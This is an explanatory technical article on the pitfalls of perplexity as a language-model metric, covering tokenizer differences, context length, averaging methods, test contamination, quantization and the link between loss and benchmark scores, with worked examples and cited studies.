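Model B has half the perplexity of model A, although the two predict the text equally well. B makes more predictions, and each is easier on average. The last row removes the difference by dividing by the number of bytes, which is the same for both models. (In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.) The conversion is:

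bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

A perplexity can also be converted from one tokenizer to another:

perplexity of B in A's tokens = (perplexity of B)^(B's tokens / A's tokens)

In the example this gives 4^(300/200) = 8, the same as model A. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, applied the formula to 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral 8x7B's tokenizer split the articles into 328,704 tokens, 13.8% more than Llama 3's. Converting to Llama 3's tokens raised Mixtral's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99 and that of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 4.74 to 4.90, so Gemma, which had been behind, was now slightly ahead.

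Some papers report byte-level perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) needed a measure like this because its method builds longer tokens while the model runs. One of its models had a byte-level perplexity of 1.96 on web text, against 1.82 for the original model. The gap looks small because the scores are per byte. With a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token, the same scores would be per-token perplexities of about 14.8 and 11.0.

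A developer can also change tokenizers between its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's published loss curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

### What bits per byte does not correct

A tokenizer always splits "raining" the same way, perhaps into "rain" and "ing", but the model also gives some probability to other splits, such as "ra", "in" and "ing". The true probability of the string is the sum over all possible splits. The usual calculation counts only one, so it slightly overstates the surprisal. If the other splits of the 1,000-byte text had the same total probability as the standard one, counting them would double the probability and reduce the surprisal by one bit out of 600. In *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of text, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues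 (2023) cite measurements in which the difference is typically below 0.5%.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, found a larger effect by scoring untrained models, which give every token in their vocabulary about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, such a model needs 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, it needs 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. On English web text, with a common type of tokenizer, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. The scores for two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte, which is more than the 0.80 bits per byte that the smallest Qwen3 model needed in total on news articles.

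Training probably removes much of this gap, since any trained model learns how common each token is. The gap is also a real difference in file length, because choosing thousands of common English strings as tokens uses knowledge of English, which makes the files shorter. Bits per byte is therefore a fair score for a tokenizer and a model together, but it doesn't isolate the model's contribution. Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that no metric can give the best score only to the true probabilities, always give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score whatever their tokenizers. Magnusson and colleagues recommend using the same tokenizer for every model where possible, and bits per byte where it isn't.

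Bits per byte is misleading between languages because some scripts need more bytes than others. In the standard encoding, a Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character typically takes three. If a model finds a sentence and its translation equally surprising, the version with more bytes gets the lower (better) score. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, using translations of the same texts. Perplexity ranked the models mainly by vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies scoring best in every language. Bits per byte ranked Chinese last, because Chinese text takes up fewer bytes. The paper recommends comparing the total surprisal of the translated texts without dividing by anything. Across languages, that total had almost no correlation with the number of bytes (0.14), while bits per byte had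 a correlation of −0.94. The method requires translations that carry the same content.

### How much context each token gets

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, its context window. An evaluator has to cut longer documents into pieces, and the first tokens of each piece then have little context or none. Suppose a model needs 5 bits for each of the first 100 tokens in a piece and 3 bits for each token after that. Its score on a long document depends on the cutting:

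| How the evaluator cuts the document | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces of 200 tokens | 4 | 16 |
| Separate pieces of 1,000 tokens | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens, scoring only the last 900 of each | about 3 | about 8 |

The last method, called a sliding window, gives nearly every token a reasonable amount of context, but the model has to process the overlapping tokens twice. Magnusson and colleagues used separate pieces, which need the least computation.

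Short documents cause the opposite problem because they don't fill the window. Some evaluators join them end to end, as developers usually do in training. The model can then use one document to predict the next, which helps when they come from the same source. Magnusson and colleagues scored each document separately because this is closer to how people use models. Their results still depended on document length. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long threads from the message board 4chan had low ones. They attribute this difference mostly to the amount of context, so the difference is poor evidence about which community's language the models had learned better.

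### One kind of text does not stand for another

The Dow Jones model's perplexity doubled on Associated Press newswire. Paloma reports much larger increases. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with a billion parameters each, using the same tokenizer but different training corpora. Three of the corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other three also included sources such as books, code and academic papers.

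One of the web-only models had a perplexity of 14 on a set of academic papers and 391,171 on another set that overlaps with it. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so on the second set it did far worse than a model that gave every token the same probability. The papers in the two sets had been prepared differently, and the second set contained a lot of LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset formulas. The model's training corpus was cleaned with a single set of filters, which may have removed nearly all LaTeX. The perplexity of 391,171 evidently reflects the format of the files more than the model's knowledge of science.

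As training continued from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, this model got worse on 65 kinds of text, and another of the web-only models got worse on 43. That second model improved on Reddit's science questions but got worse on its dating advice, perhaps because the filters on the model's training data blocked words common in discussions of sex. An average over all 546 kinds of text would hide both changes.

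The choice of text may matter less for ranking models that differ greatly in size and age. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov scored the base versions of 19 models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, although individual datasets inside each mix sometimes agreed less well. Ivanov's models came from developers who train on broad collections of text, while three of Paloma's were trained only on filtered web pages. A single well-chosen mix may be enough to show that one such model predicts text much better than another, but not that it is better on legal contracts or Java code.

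The sample also has to be large enough to give a consistent score. Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 random samples at each of several sizes from one corpus and found that scores varied less between larger samples. They set targets of a million tokens for each source and 100,000 for each kind of text within it.

### Averaging by token, by document or by domain

Suppose a test set has two documents, one of 900 tokens and one of 100. A model needs 2 bits per token on the first and 6 on the second. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 2.4 bits, a perplexity of 5.3. Averaging the two documents' per-token log-losses gives 4 bits, a perplexity of 16. Averaging their perplexities, 4 and 64, gives 34.

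The average over tokens corresponds to the length of the compressed file. It also gives long documents more weight, so a test set with a few books and many short messages mostly measures how well a model predicts books. Averaging over documents gives each message the same weight as a book. Magnusson and colleagues report the average over tokens and also an average of perplexities in which each kind of text within a source counts equally. The second average reveals weaknesses that the first can hide, but one extreme value can dominate it. The kind of text with the perplexity of 391,171 is one of seven in its source, so the source's average would be above 55,000 even if the model had predicted the other six perfectly.

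### Test text that leaked into training

Holding test documents out of training doesn't always keep their text out of the training data, because other documents may quote them. A famous speech, for example, appears in many places on the web. Magnusson and colleagues cite an experiment in which near copies of test documents in the training data lowered perplexity on those documents by several points.

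Paloma searched the training corpora for paragraphs that also occurred in the test text, ignoring very short ones, which can match by coincidence. It deleted every training document that contained a match, which removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents, depending on the corpus. It did not apply this filter to code, because lines of code are so short and repetitive that matches mean little. The scores on code are therefore not protected against overlap between the training and test text.

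Only someone who controls a model's training can remove test text from the training data. For finished models, an evaluator can use text published after the training data was collected, as Ivanov did. Once newer models have trained on that text, the evaluator has to replace it and rerun the older models on the new text to compare them. Evaluators can also use private text. OpenAI measured its loss curve on code from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Other developers can't check a score on private text or test their own models on it.

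### Post-trained models and forbidden symbols

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text that people wrote. Post-training changes its probabilities so that it writes useful answers. Where a forum post continues with an insult, a chatbot may give more probability to a polite explanation. Its perplexity on the forum will then be higher than its base model's, even though it is much better at answering questions. A chatbot's score on raw text therefore can't be compared directly with a base model's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, which Anthropic has also published for its models, doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning.

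The format of the test can also put base models at a disadvantage. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for an open-source evaluation tool, warns that base models are sensitive to labels marking the turns of a chat and recommends neutral formatting such as line breaks. The tool can also score only the answer to a question, using the question as context. This is a sensible way to test answers, but the score isn't comparable with one computed over the whole text.

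Post-training can also rule out some outputs. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it "can be arbitrarily capable". A zero probability in an n-gram model usually meant that the phrase was missing from its training data, whereas this model might have learned exactly where a Z belongs and still be unable to output one.

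A tiny but nonzero probability has a limited effect on perplexity. If a model averages 3 bits per token over 1,000 tokens and one very improbable token adds another 100 bits, the log-loss rises to 3.1 and the perplexity from 8 to about 8.6. But the evaluator has to use the model's full set of probabilities. Many chat services choose each token only from the most likely candidates and set the probabilities of all others to zero, which would make the perplexity infinite on almost any long text. Leaving out the zero-probability tokens makes the score finite, but only by making the text easier to predict. Paloma's version of the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, has a similar problem because it replaces uncommon words with a single "unknown" token.

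### What a fair report has to state

Two perplexity scores can't be compared unless we know the conditions under which each was measured. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives several of these conditions in a short passage. It states the formula for bits per byte and identifies its test set, a public list of 18,523 documents from sources such as web pages, books, Reddit and Wikipedia. A reader can therefore score another model on the same documents, which the developers of OLMo 3 had also used.

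Marin's tool handles details that papers often omit. It can pin a dataset to an exact version, since public datasets change. By default it uses at most 256 documents from each dataset and 32 kilobytes of each document, with a maximum input of 4,096 tokens. It assigns each token's surprisal to the bytes the token covers, so models with different tokenizers can be compared on the same stretch of text.

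A complete report would read something like this: "Base model, 0.80 bits per byte; 2,000 news articles, dataset version 3, all published after the training data was collected; articles scored separately in non-overlapping pieces of 4,096 tokens; total bits divided by total bytes." If the score is a perplexity, the report also has to name the tokenizer. Magnusson and colleagues would add the number of parameters and training tokens, because a lower score may simply come from a larger model or more training. They would also note anything the evaluator couldn't control.

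Evaluators of finished models often can't control the training data. Marin's documentation advises treating a surprising score on a single example as a hypothesis, and checking where the text came from before concluding that the model has an ability.

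## What an average over tokens hides

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens ends with a question and its one-token answer. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. A second model predicts the other 999 tokens equally well but gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. With natural logarithms, the unit of surprisal is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The answer's surprisal is 0.105 nats for the first model and 4.605 for the second, but the average divides this difference by 1,000:

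difference in log-loss = (4.605 − 0.105) / 1,000 = 0.0045 nats

ratio of perplexities = e^0.0045 = 1.0045

If the first model has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8.036, less than half a percent higher. A larger test set doesn't widen this gap. Over 1,000 such texts, models that pick their answers according to these probabilities would get about 900 and 10 questions right, respectively, but their perplexities would still differ by 0.45%. The second model could match the first model's perplexity by giving each of the other 999 tokens 0.45% more probability, for instance 0.502 instead of 0.5.

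This example assumes that a single token decides whether the model has done its task. Long documents provide some of the best evidence that real abilities can depend on a small share of the tokens.

### Tokens that need distant text

Developers who extended their models' context windows used to cite low perplexity on long documents as evidence of success. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argued that a low score may only mean that the model predicts well from nearby text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by scoring different kinds of tokens separately.

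Fang and colleagues used LongEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of named lines, each containing a number, and has to give the number from the line it is asked about. The standard response repeats the wording of the question before it gives the number. A model can predict the repeated words from the question alone, but it has to find the right line to predict the number. They varied the length of the list from about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. For both models they tried, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other words hardly tracked it.

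Ordinary documents don't have marked answers. To find the tokens that depend on distant text, Fang and colleagues take the distant text away. An evaluator model scores each token twice, once with all the earlier text and once with only the last K tokens:

long-short difference = ln P(token | all earlier text) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

For example, a story might introduce Sarah's dog Buddy on the first page and mention much later that Sarah is playing with Buddy. If the evaluator gives the second "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 with the whole story and 0.1 with only the last few sentences, the difference in log probability is ln 8, or 2.08.

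LongPPL is the perplexity on tokens that meet two conditions. The long-short difference must be above 2, which means the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The token must also have a probability above 0.135 with the full text, which excludes tokens that are still hard to predict. On LongEval, the first condition alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and both conditions together did so with 98.2% accuracy.

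Fang and colleagues then calculated both kinds of perplexity for nine models on 50 government reports, in which fewer than 10% of tokens had a long-short difference above 2. The table shows how each kind of perplexity correlated with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher benchmark scores.

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
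|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The paper's graphs give slightly different correlations for ordinary perplexity (−0.18, 0.24 and 0.27). With only nine models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

LongPPL depends on a good choice of tokens. In the main results, an evaluator model with 72 billion parameters chose them, and one with 8 billion worked about as well. But when each model chose its own tokens, LongPPL no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Replacing the sharp cut-off with gradual weights weakened the correlation with LongBench to −0.43, so giving context-dependent tokens somewhat more weight than the others isn't enough.

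Fang and colleagues also changed the training loss, giving tokens up to five times the usual weight if distant text made them more probable. After 200 steps of training on books with this loss, Llama 2 7B scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% with the usual loss. This is more direct evidence that these tokens matter than a correlation across nine models. The gain was smaller when the training text was scientific papers, at 16% compared with 14%.

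The nine models came from different developers and differed in their training data and tokenizers, both of which affect perplexity. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *Cracks in the Foundation* by training 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then extending the context windows with 10 billion tokens of longer text. The models differed mainly in four design choices, such as whether some layers could use only the nearest 4,096 tokens. Their scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with inputs of 32,000 tokens.

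The next table shows how much of the variation in HELMET scores each measure explains. An R² of 1 would mean all of it.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-text stage | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on samples of academic text and code | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 samples | 0.39 |
| Number of unfavourable design choices, from 0 to 4 | 0.67 |

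Counting design choices predicted the scores far better than any measure of loss. LongPPL agreed closely with HELMET. The correlations were weak partly because the models were nearly equal on short texts, so their perplexities varied little. Bertsch and colleagues also measured perplexity on the 11 samples before the long-text stage, so those figures are forecasts. But a developer choosing between designs also has to rely on forecasts, and nearly equal perplexities would have hidden a difference of up to 26.5 points.

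A large improvement in perplexity can still leave a model unable to do the task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B, which was built for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, on arithmetic problems of 16,384 tokens. Rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, a common way to extend the context window, lowered perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. On the answer tokens, perplexity was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that results from giving each digit from 0 to 9 the same probability.

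LongPPL isn't a general replacement for perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several ways of writing out short step-by-step solutions. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well each way worked, while two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62. Distant context probably mattered too little in these short texts for LongPPL's selection of tokens to help.

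Averaging over tokens causes a similar problem for speech models, whose tokens stand for short stretches of sound. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) replaced perplexity over all tokens with several other measures, which agreed better with human ratings. The new measures changed how the models compared, and the best model came much closer to human performance.

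### Where one architecture falls behind another

In the long-context studies, large differences in ability barely changed the average. Even when the average does show a difference, it can mislead readers about what the difference is. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a comparison of two ways for a model to use earlier text. Attention, the method in Transformers, compares each token directly with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Gated convolutions, which take less, combine earlier tokens according to a fixed pattern of distances and then adjust the result by multiplication.

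Arora and colleagues trained 17 models of both kinds on the same data. The convolution models had slightly higher perplexities. To see whether this gap was spread evenly across tokens, the team singled out tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the text. For example, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared, a model can recall "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. This excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can predict without looking back. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives the perplexities of three of the smaller models.

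| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena (convolution), 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV (convolution), 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

On recall tokens, the convolution models' perplexity is more than twice the attention model's, which accounts for their entire deficit. They are slightly better than the attention model on the other 93.6% of tokens. Across the gated-convolution models, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model twenty times its size had 3.43.

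The rule for finding recall tokens misses recall of a fact in different words, and it includes some repeated pairs that a model could have predicted anyway. But the diagnosis led Arora and colleagues to add a form of attention limited to repeated pairs, and the best of these hybrid models closed 97.4% of the gap.

More recent work on more efficient architectures also scores selected tokens. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) added a memory component to several such models and tested them on 950 questions about documents averaging 17,421 tokens. It calculated perplexity only on the reference answers. This kept thousands of document tokens out of the average and avoided grading free-form answers, which base models tend to write badly.

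### Lowering the average with easy tokens

Adding predictable tokens to a text lowers its perplexity even if the model gets no better at predicting the original tokens. Suppose a model needs 3 bits per token on sentences of 20 tokens, which is a perplexity of 8. Someone then adds eight marker tokens to the end of every sentence, always the same eight in the same order. A model that has learned the pattern needs almost no bits for them. The total for each sentence is still 60 bits, but the average is now over 28 tokens:

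log-loss = 60/28 = 2.14 bits, perplexity = 2^2.14 = 4.4

Something close to this happened when Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025) tried to shorten what a model has to keep in memory. In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, they retrained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise each sentence in a few special "gist" tokens placed at its end. When the model processes later sentences, it can use the gist tokens but not the original sentence. The table compares perplexity on PG19, a collection of old books, with accuracy on two of the benchmarks they used.

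| Gist tokens per sentence | Perplexity on PG19 | ARC, % | HellaSwag, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.64 | 59.2 | 70.9 |
| 1 | 12.83 | 49.8 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 11.29 | 53.6 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 9.24 | 54.6 | 68.1 |
| 8 | 7.17 | 55.2 | 67.9 |

With eight gist tokens, the model has a much lower perplexity than the original but does worse on both benchmarks. Tarasov and colleagues explain that gist tokens are easy to predict because they come in a fixed order. When they left out all but the last gist token of each sentence, perplexity rose considerably. They kept the last one because the model has to predict the start of the next sentence from it. They link low perplexity to higher compression, but in their table perplexity falls as the number of gist tokens rises, and more gist tokens mean less compression.

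Dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the original books would have prevented this, because extra tokens can't reduce the total or change the number of bytes. But bits per byte is still an average over the whole text, so it doesn't make a single wrong answer any more visible.

Ordinary text can have the same effect as gist tokens. In LongEval, the words that repeat the question are easy to predict, so a response that includes them has a lower perplexity than the number alone, even if the model is equally unsure of the number.

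### A proof that confident models have hidden errors

In the opening example, the second model's mistake was an assumption. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that mistakes with almost no effect on perplexity must exist for a large class of models. Their task is copying. The model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string exactly. The proof needs four assumptions:

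- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. This means roughly that the numbers encoding a token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes. Most methods in current use satisfy this.
- The model always outputs the symbol it considers most probable.
- There is an endless string of bits such that the model correctly copies its first N bits for every N. It gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.
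- No probability falls below some fixed positive number, so no surprisal is infinite.

Under these assumptions, for any margin ε above zero and every sufficiently large N, there is another string of N bits that the model copies incorrectly, although

log-perplexity on that string < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

The term −ln(1 − γ) is the highest log-perplexity the model could have on the string it copies correctly. If the model is completely certain of that string, γ is zero, and its perplexity on the strings it copies incorrectly approaches 1, the best possible score, as those strings get longer.

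The proof depends on an earlier theorem that, for Transformers of this kind, changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities. One bit is 1/N of the string, so flipping it hardly affects the output if the string is long enough. Given the changed string, the model therefore still writes out the original, with one bit wrong. That bit has a high surprisal, but the average divides it by N.

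For example, suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 zeros and gives each a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity is 1.001. If the last bit is instead a one, and the model still gives zero a probability of 0.999 there, the surprisal is 0.001 nats for each of the first 999 bits and 6.9 nats for the last. The average is 0.0079 nats, so the perplexity is 1.008, which is nearly perfect even though the model has failed to copy the string.

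Veličković and colleagues tested this pair of strings on a small Transformer they had trained to copy, and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, each model's probabilities for the two strings became more alike, and its chance of copying correctly collapsed for the string ending in a one. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its output too early.

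The theorem guarantees one failure near a string that the model copies with great confidence. It doesn't establish how long a string has to be before this happens, or how often people give a model such strings. In practice, the failure might occur when a model copies a long configuration file in which one setting differs from the usual value. The proof assumes that the model always picks the most probable symbol. If the model samples its output instead, the conclusion holds only if its confidence is high enough to make a random slip anywhere in the string unlikely.

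Most of the argument does not depend on logarithms. In the example, the share of correctly copied bits would be 99.9%, which is just as misleading as a perplexity of 1.008. The theorem is a good reason to check whether the whole copy is correct, but it is little evidence of whether perplexity ranks models correctly on typical text.

### Confidence can outweigh accuracy

A second argument by Veličković and colleagues applies even when there is only one token to predict. Consider yes-or-no questions and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. If a is the share of questions it gets right, then:

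log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Different combinations of confidence and accuracy can have the same perplexity. The paper's plots start from one model and show how accurate a more confident model has to be to match its perplexity. A model above the curve gets a better score than the starting model, and a model below it gets a worse one. Four models calculated from the formula show what can happen:

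| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 60% | 90% | 1.74 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 80% | 2.53 |
| Guessing | 60% | 50% | 2.04 |

The calibrated model makes twice as many mistakes as the hesitant one but has a lower perplexity. At 80% confidence, its perplexity would be lower with any accuracy above about 76%. The overconfident model is right far more often than the guessing one but has a higher perplexity. At 99% confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 85% to match the guessing model's perplexity.

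Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. The calibrated model is better for someone who uses the probabilities, to compress a file or decide how much to bet, while the hesitant one is better for someone who only wants the most probable answer. In this simple setting, adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy before comparing them also fixes the problem. The four perplexities then become 1.38, 1.65, 1.65 and 2.00, which matches the order of their accuracies.

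To see how often choosing by perplexity gives the wrong model in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the copy with the lowest perplexity would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. It was also one of the most confident, so its mistakes raised its perplexity sharply. The experiment covers only one small model, on a task that is notoriously hard for Transformers to extend to longer inputs, but it suggests that the main danger is in using perplexity to choose a model for inputs unlike its training data.

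### Answers that change after quantization

Quantization reduces a model's memory use by storing its weights with fewer bits. Developers often check the result by comparing perplexity or benchmark accuracy before and after. Both are averages, so gains on some tokens or questions can cancel losses on others.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports that reducing the weights of Llama 2 13B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by only 0.30 percentage points. But 9.22% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. So about 4.8% of all answers became wrong and about 4.5% became right. These two figures are close because models tend to give their wrong answers lower probabilities than their right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong answers more easily.

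Perplexity on Wikipedia text hid changes in the same way. It was similar before and after quantization, while the probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell by roughly equal amounts. Dutta and colleagues illustrated this by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. At the highest noise level, perplexity was still 5.70, but the model's top choice was correct for 21.5% of tokens, down from 61.3%. The analogy is extreme, because noise that large leaves probabilities that no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them would raise the perplexity.

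Changed answers are still common in newer models. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantization of the smallest Qwen3 model and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy had an accuracy of 49.5%, against 49.6% for the original, and gave a different answer to 5.0% of the questions. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8%. (These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues left out.)

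Perplexity can even improve while a model's internal workings change. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examined "features", patterns of internal activity that researchers use to interpret a model. A 7-bit version of Gemma had lower perplexity than the original, but nearly one in five features had degraded. In a 6-bit version, about half the features fell below the study's threshold for survival. The 6-bit version's perplexity improved when measured with a sliding window but got worse when measured on separate pieces of text.

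*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied methods that round the intermediate values a model calculates as it runs. On questions the model had to answer from memory, accuracy mostly fell by at least the same fraction as perplexity rose, and by up to about twice that fraction. A clear rise in perplexity was therefore a warning of lost accuracy, but it tended to understate the loss.

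Dutta and colleagues recommend also reporting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities and the quantized model's. The divergence is never negative, so changes at different tokens can't cancel. But a few tokens with very large values can dominate the average, although each can change only one choice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares the average divergence with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, total variation was close to the share of positions at which the top token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of compression methods tested on different models and texts. The method that changed more tokens had the lower average divergence in 11% of these pairs,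 but the lower total variation in only 1%.

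## How closely perplexity tracks what models can do

Speech researchers were the first to find that better prediction doesn't always mean better performance. They judged a recogniser by its word error rate, which compares its output with a correct transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / (words in the transcript)

If a speech recogniser gets two words of a twenty-word sentence wrong, misses one and adds one, its word error rate is 4/20, or 20%. Better language models often lowered this rate, as on the Resource Management task. By the late 1990s, though, researchers knew of many cases in which perplexity had fallen but the error rate hadn't. Ueberla was already looking for a better measure in 1997.

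One reason perplexity doesn't always track speech recognition errors is that a recogniser compares candidate words with each other. Suppose a speaker says "there", and "their" fits the sound equally well. A language model gives "there" a probability of 0.01 and "their" 0.02, so the recogniser writes "their". A second model doubles both probabilities, to 0.02 and 0.04. This lowers the surprisal of the correct word by one bit, but the recogniser still writes "their" because it is still twice as probable. A third model gives "there" 0.01 and "their" 0.005. Its surprisal on "there" is the same as the first model's, but the recogniser now gets the word right.

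### From loss to benchmark scores

Large language models are compared by benchmark scores instead of word error rate. Perplexity tracks these scores closely when the models differ widely. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, a model's perplexity strongly predicts how well it learns a task from examples in its prompt. This holds regardless of the model's size, so a large model early in training and a small one much later should do about equally well if their perplexities match. Perplexity also predicts behaviour better than parameter count or the amount of training computation does.

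The same 2022 research on models in training found that loss can fall even as models give more probability to grammatical sentences with made-up content. Small and large models both do this at first, but only the larger ones eventually learn to make such sentences less probable.

Finished models show a similar pattern. Among 31 public models from several organisations, average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as the models get better at compressing outside text. The averages cover 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. At first sight, this conflicts with the long-context studies, where ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with benchmark scores.

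Part of the answer is the spread of the models. Suppose that differences in loss move benchmark scores by 10 points (one standard deviation) across a group of models, and everything else that affects scores moves them by 3 points. If the two are independent, the size of the correlation is:

10 / √(10² + 3²) = 0.96

Suppose instead that a group of models has nearly equal losses, so that differences in loss move their scores by only 1 point, while the other influences are as large as before. The correlation drops to 1/√(1² + 3²) = 0.32, even though a given change in loss has the same effect on ability in both groups. This lower correlation applies to a developer choosing between two designs with similar losses, while the higher one usually applies to a reader comparing a model from 2022 with one from 2026.

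Individual benchmarks are harder to predict than averages. Accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve, staying near chance while the model is weak, rising steeply and then levelling off near the maximum. Take a test with four options per question, where accuracy depends on loss in this way:

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 1)))

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 26% |
| 1.2 | 34% |
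| 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 99% |

The loss falls by the same amount in each row, but the gain in accuracy ranges from 8 points to 29. The later gains would be hard to predict from the first two rows alone. Accuracy rises at different losses on different benchmarks, which may be why an average over 12 of them looks much straighter than any single one would.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.125 and the most likely wrong answer 0.10. After more training, the correct answer has 0.25 and the wrong one 0.30. The surprisal of the correct answer has fallen from 3 bits to 2, but the model now chooses the wrong answer. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting how probability moves among the specific wrong answers. Pretraining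 loss doesn't depend on them, which helps to explain why its trends are so much more regular.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses a series of small models to predict a larger model's loss on a task, and then its accuracy. It tested this method on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. On four of eight tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on these tasks also varied a lot between copies of the model saved shortly before the end of training, so even a perfect forecast of the trend would have missed some individual results.

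The relation between losses also depends on the training data. In work covering six pretraining datasets and 11 tasks, researchers translated loss curves from one dataset to another and found that fitting several datasets together can predict results on a new one better than fitting the new one alone. They have to estimate the translation, though, and the same loss may go with different task performance after training on different datasets.

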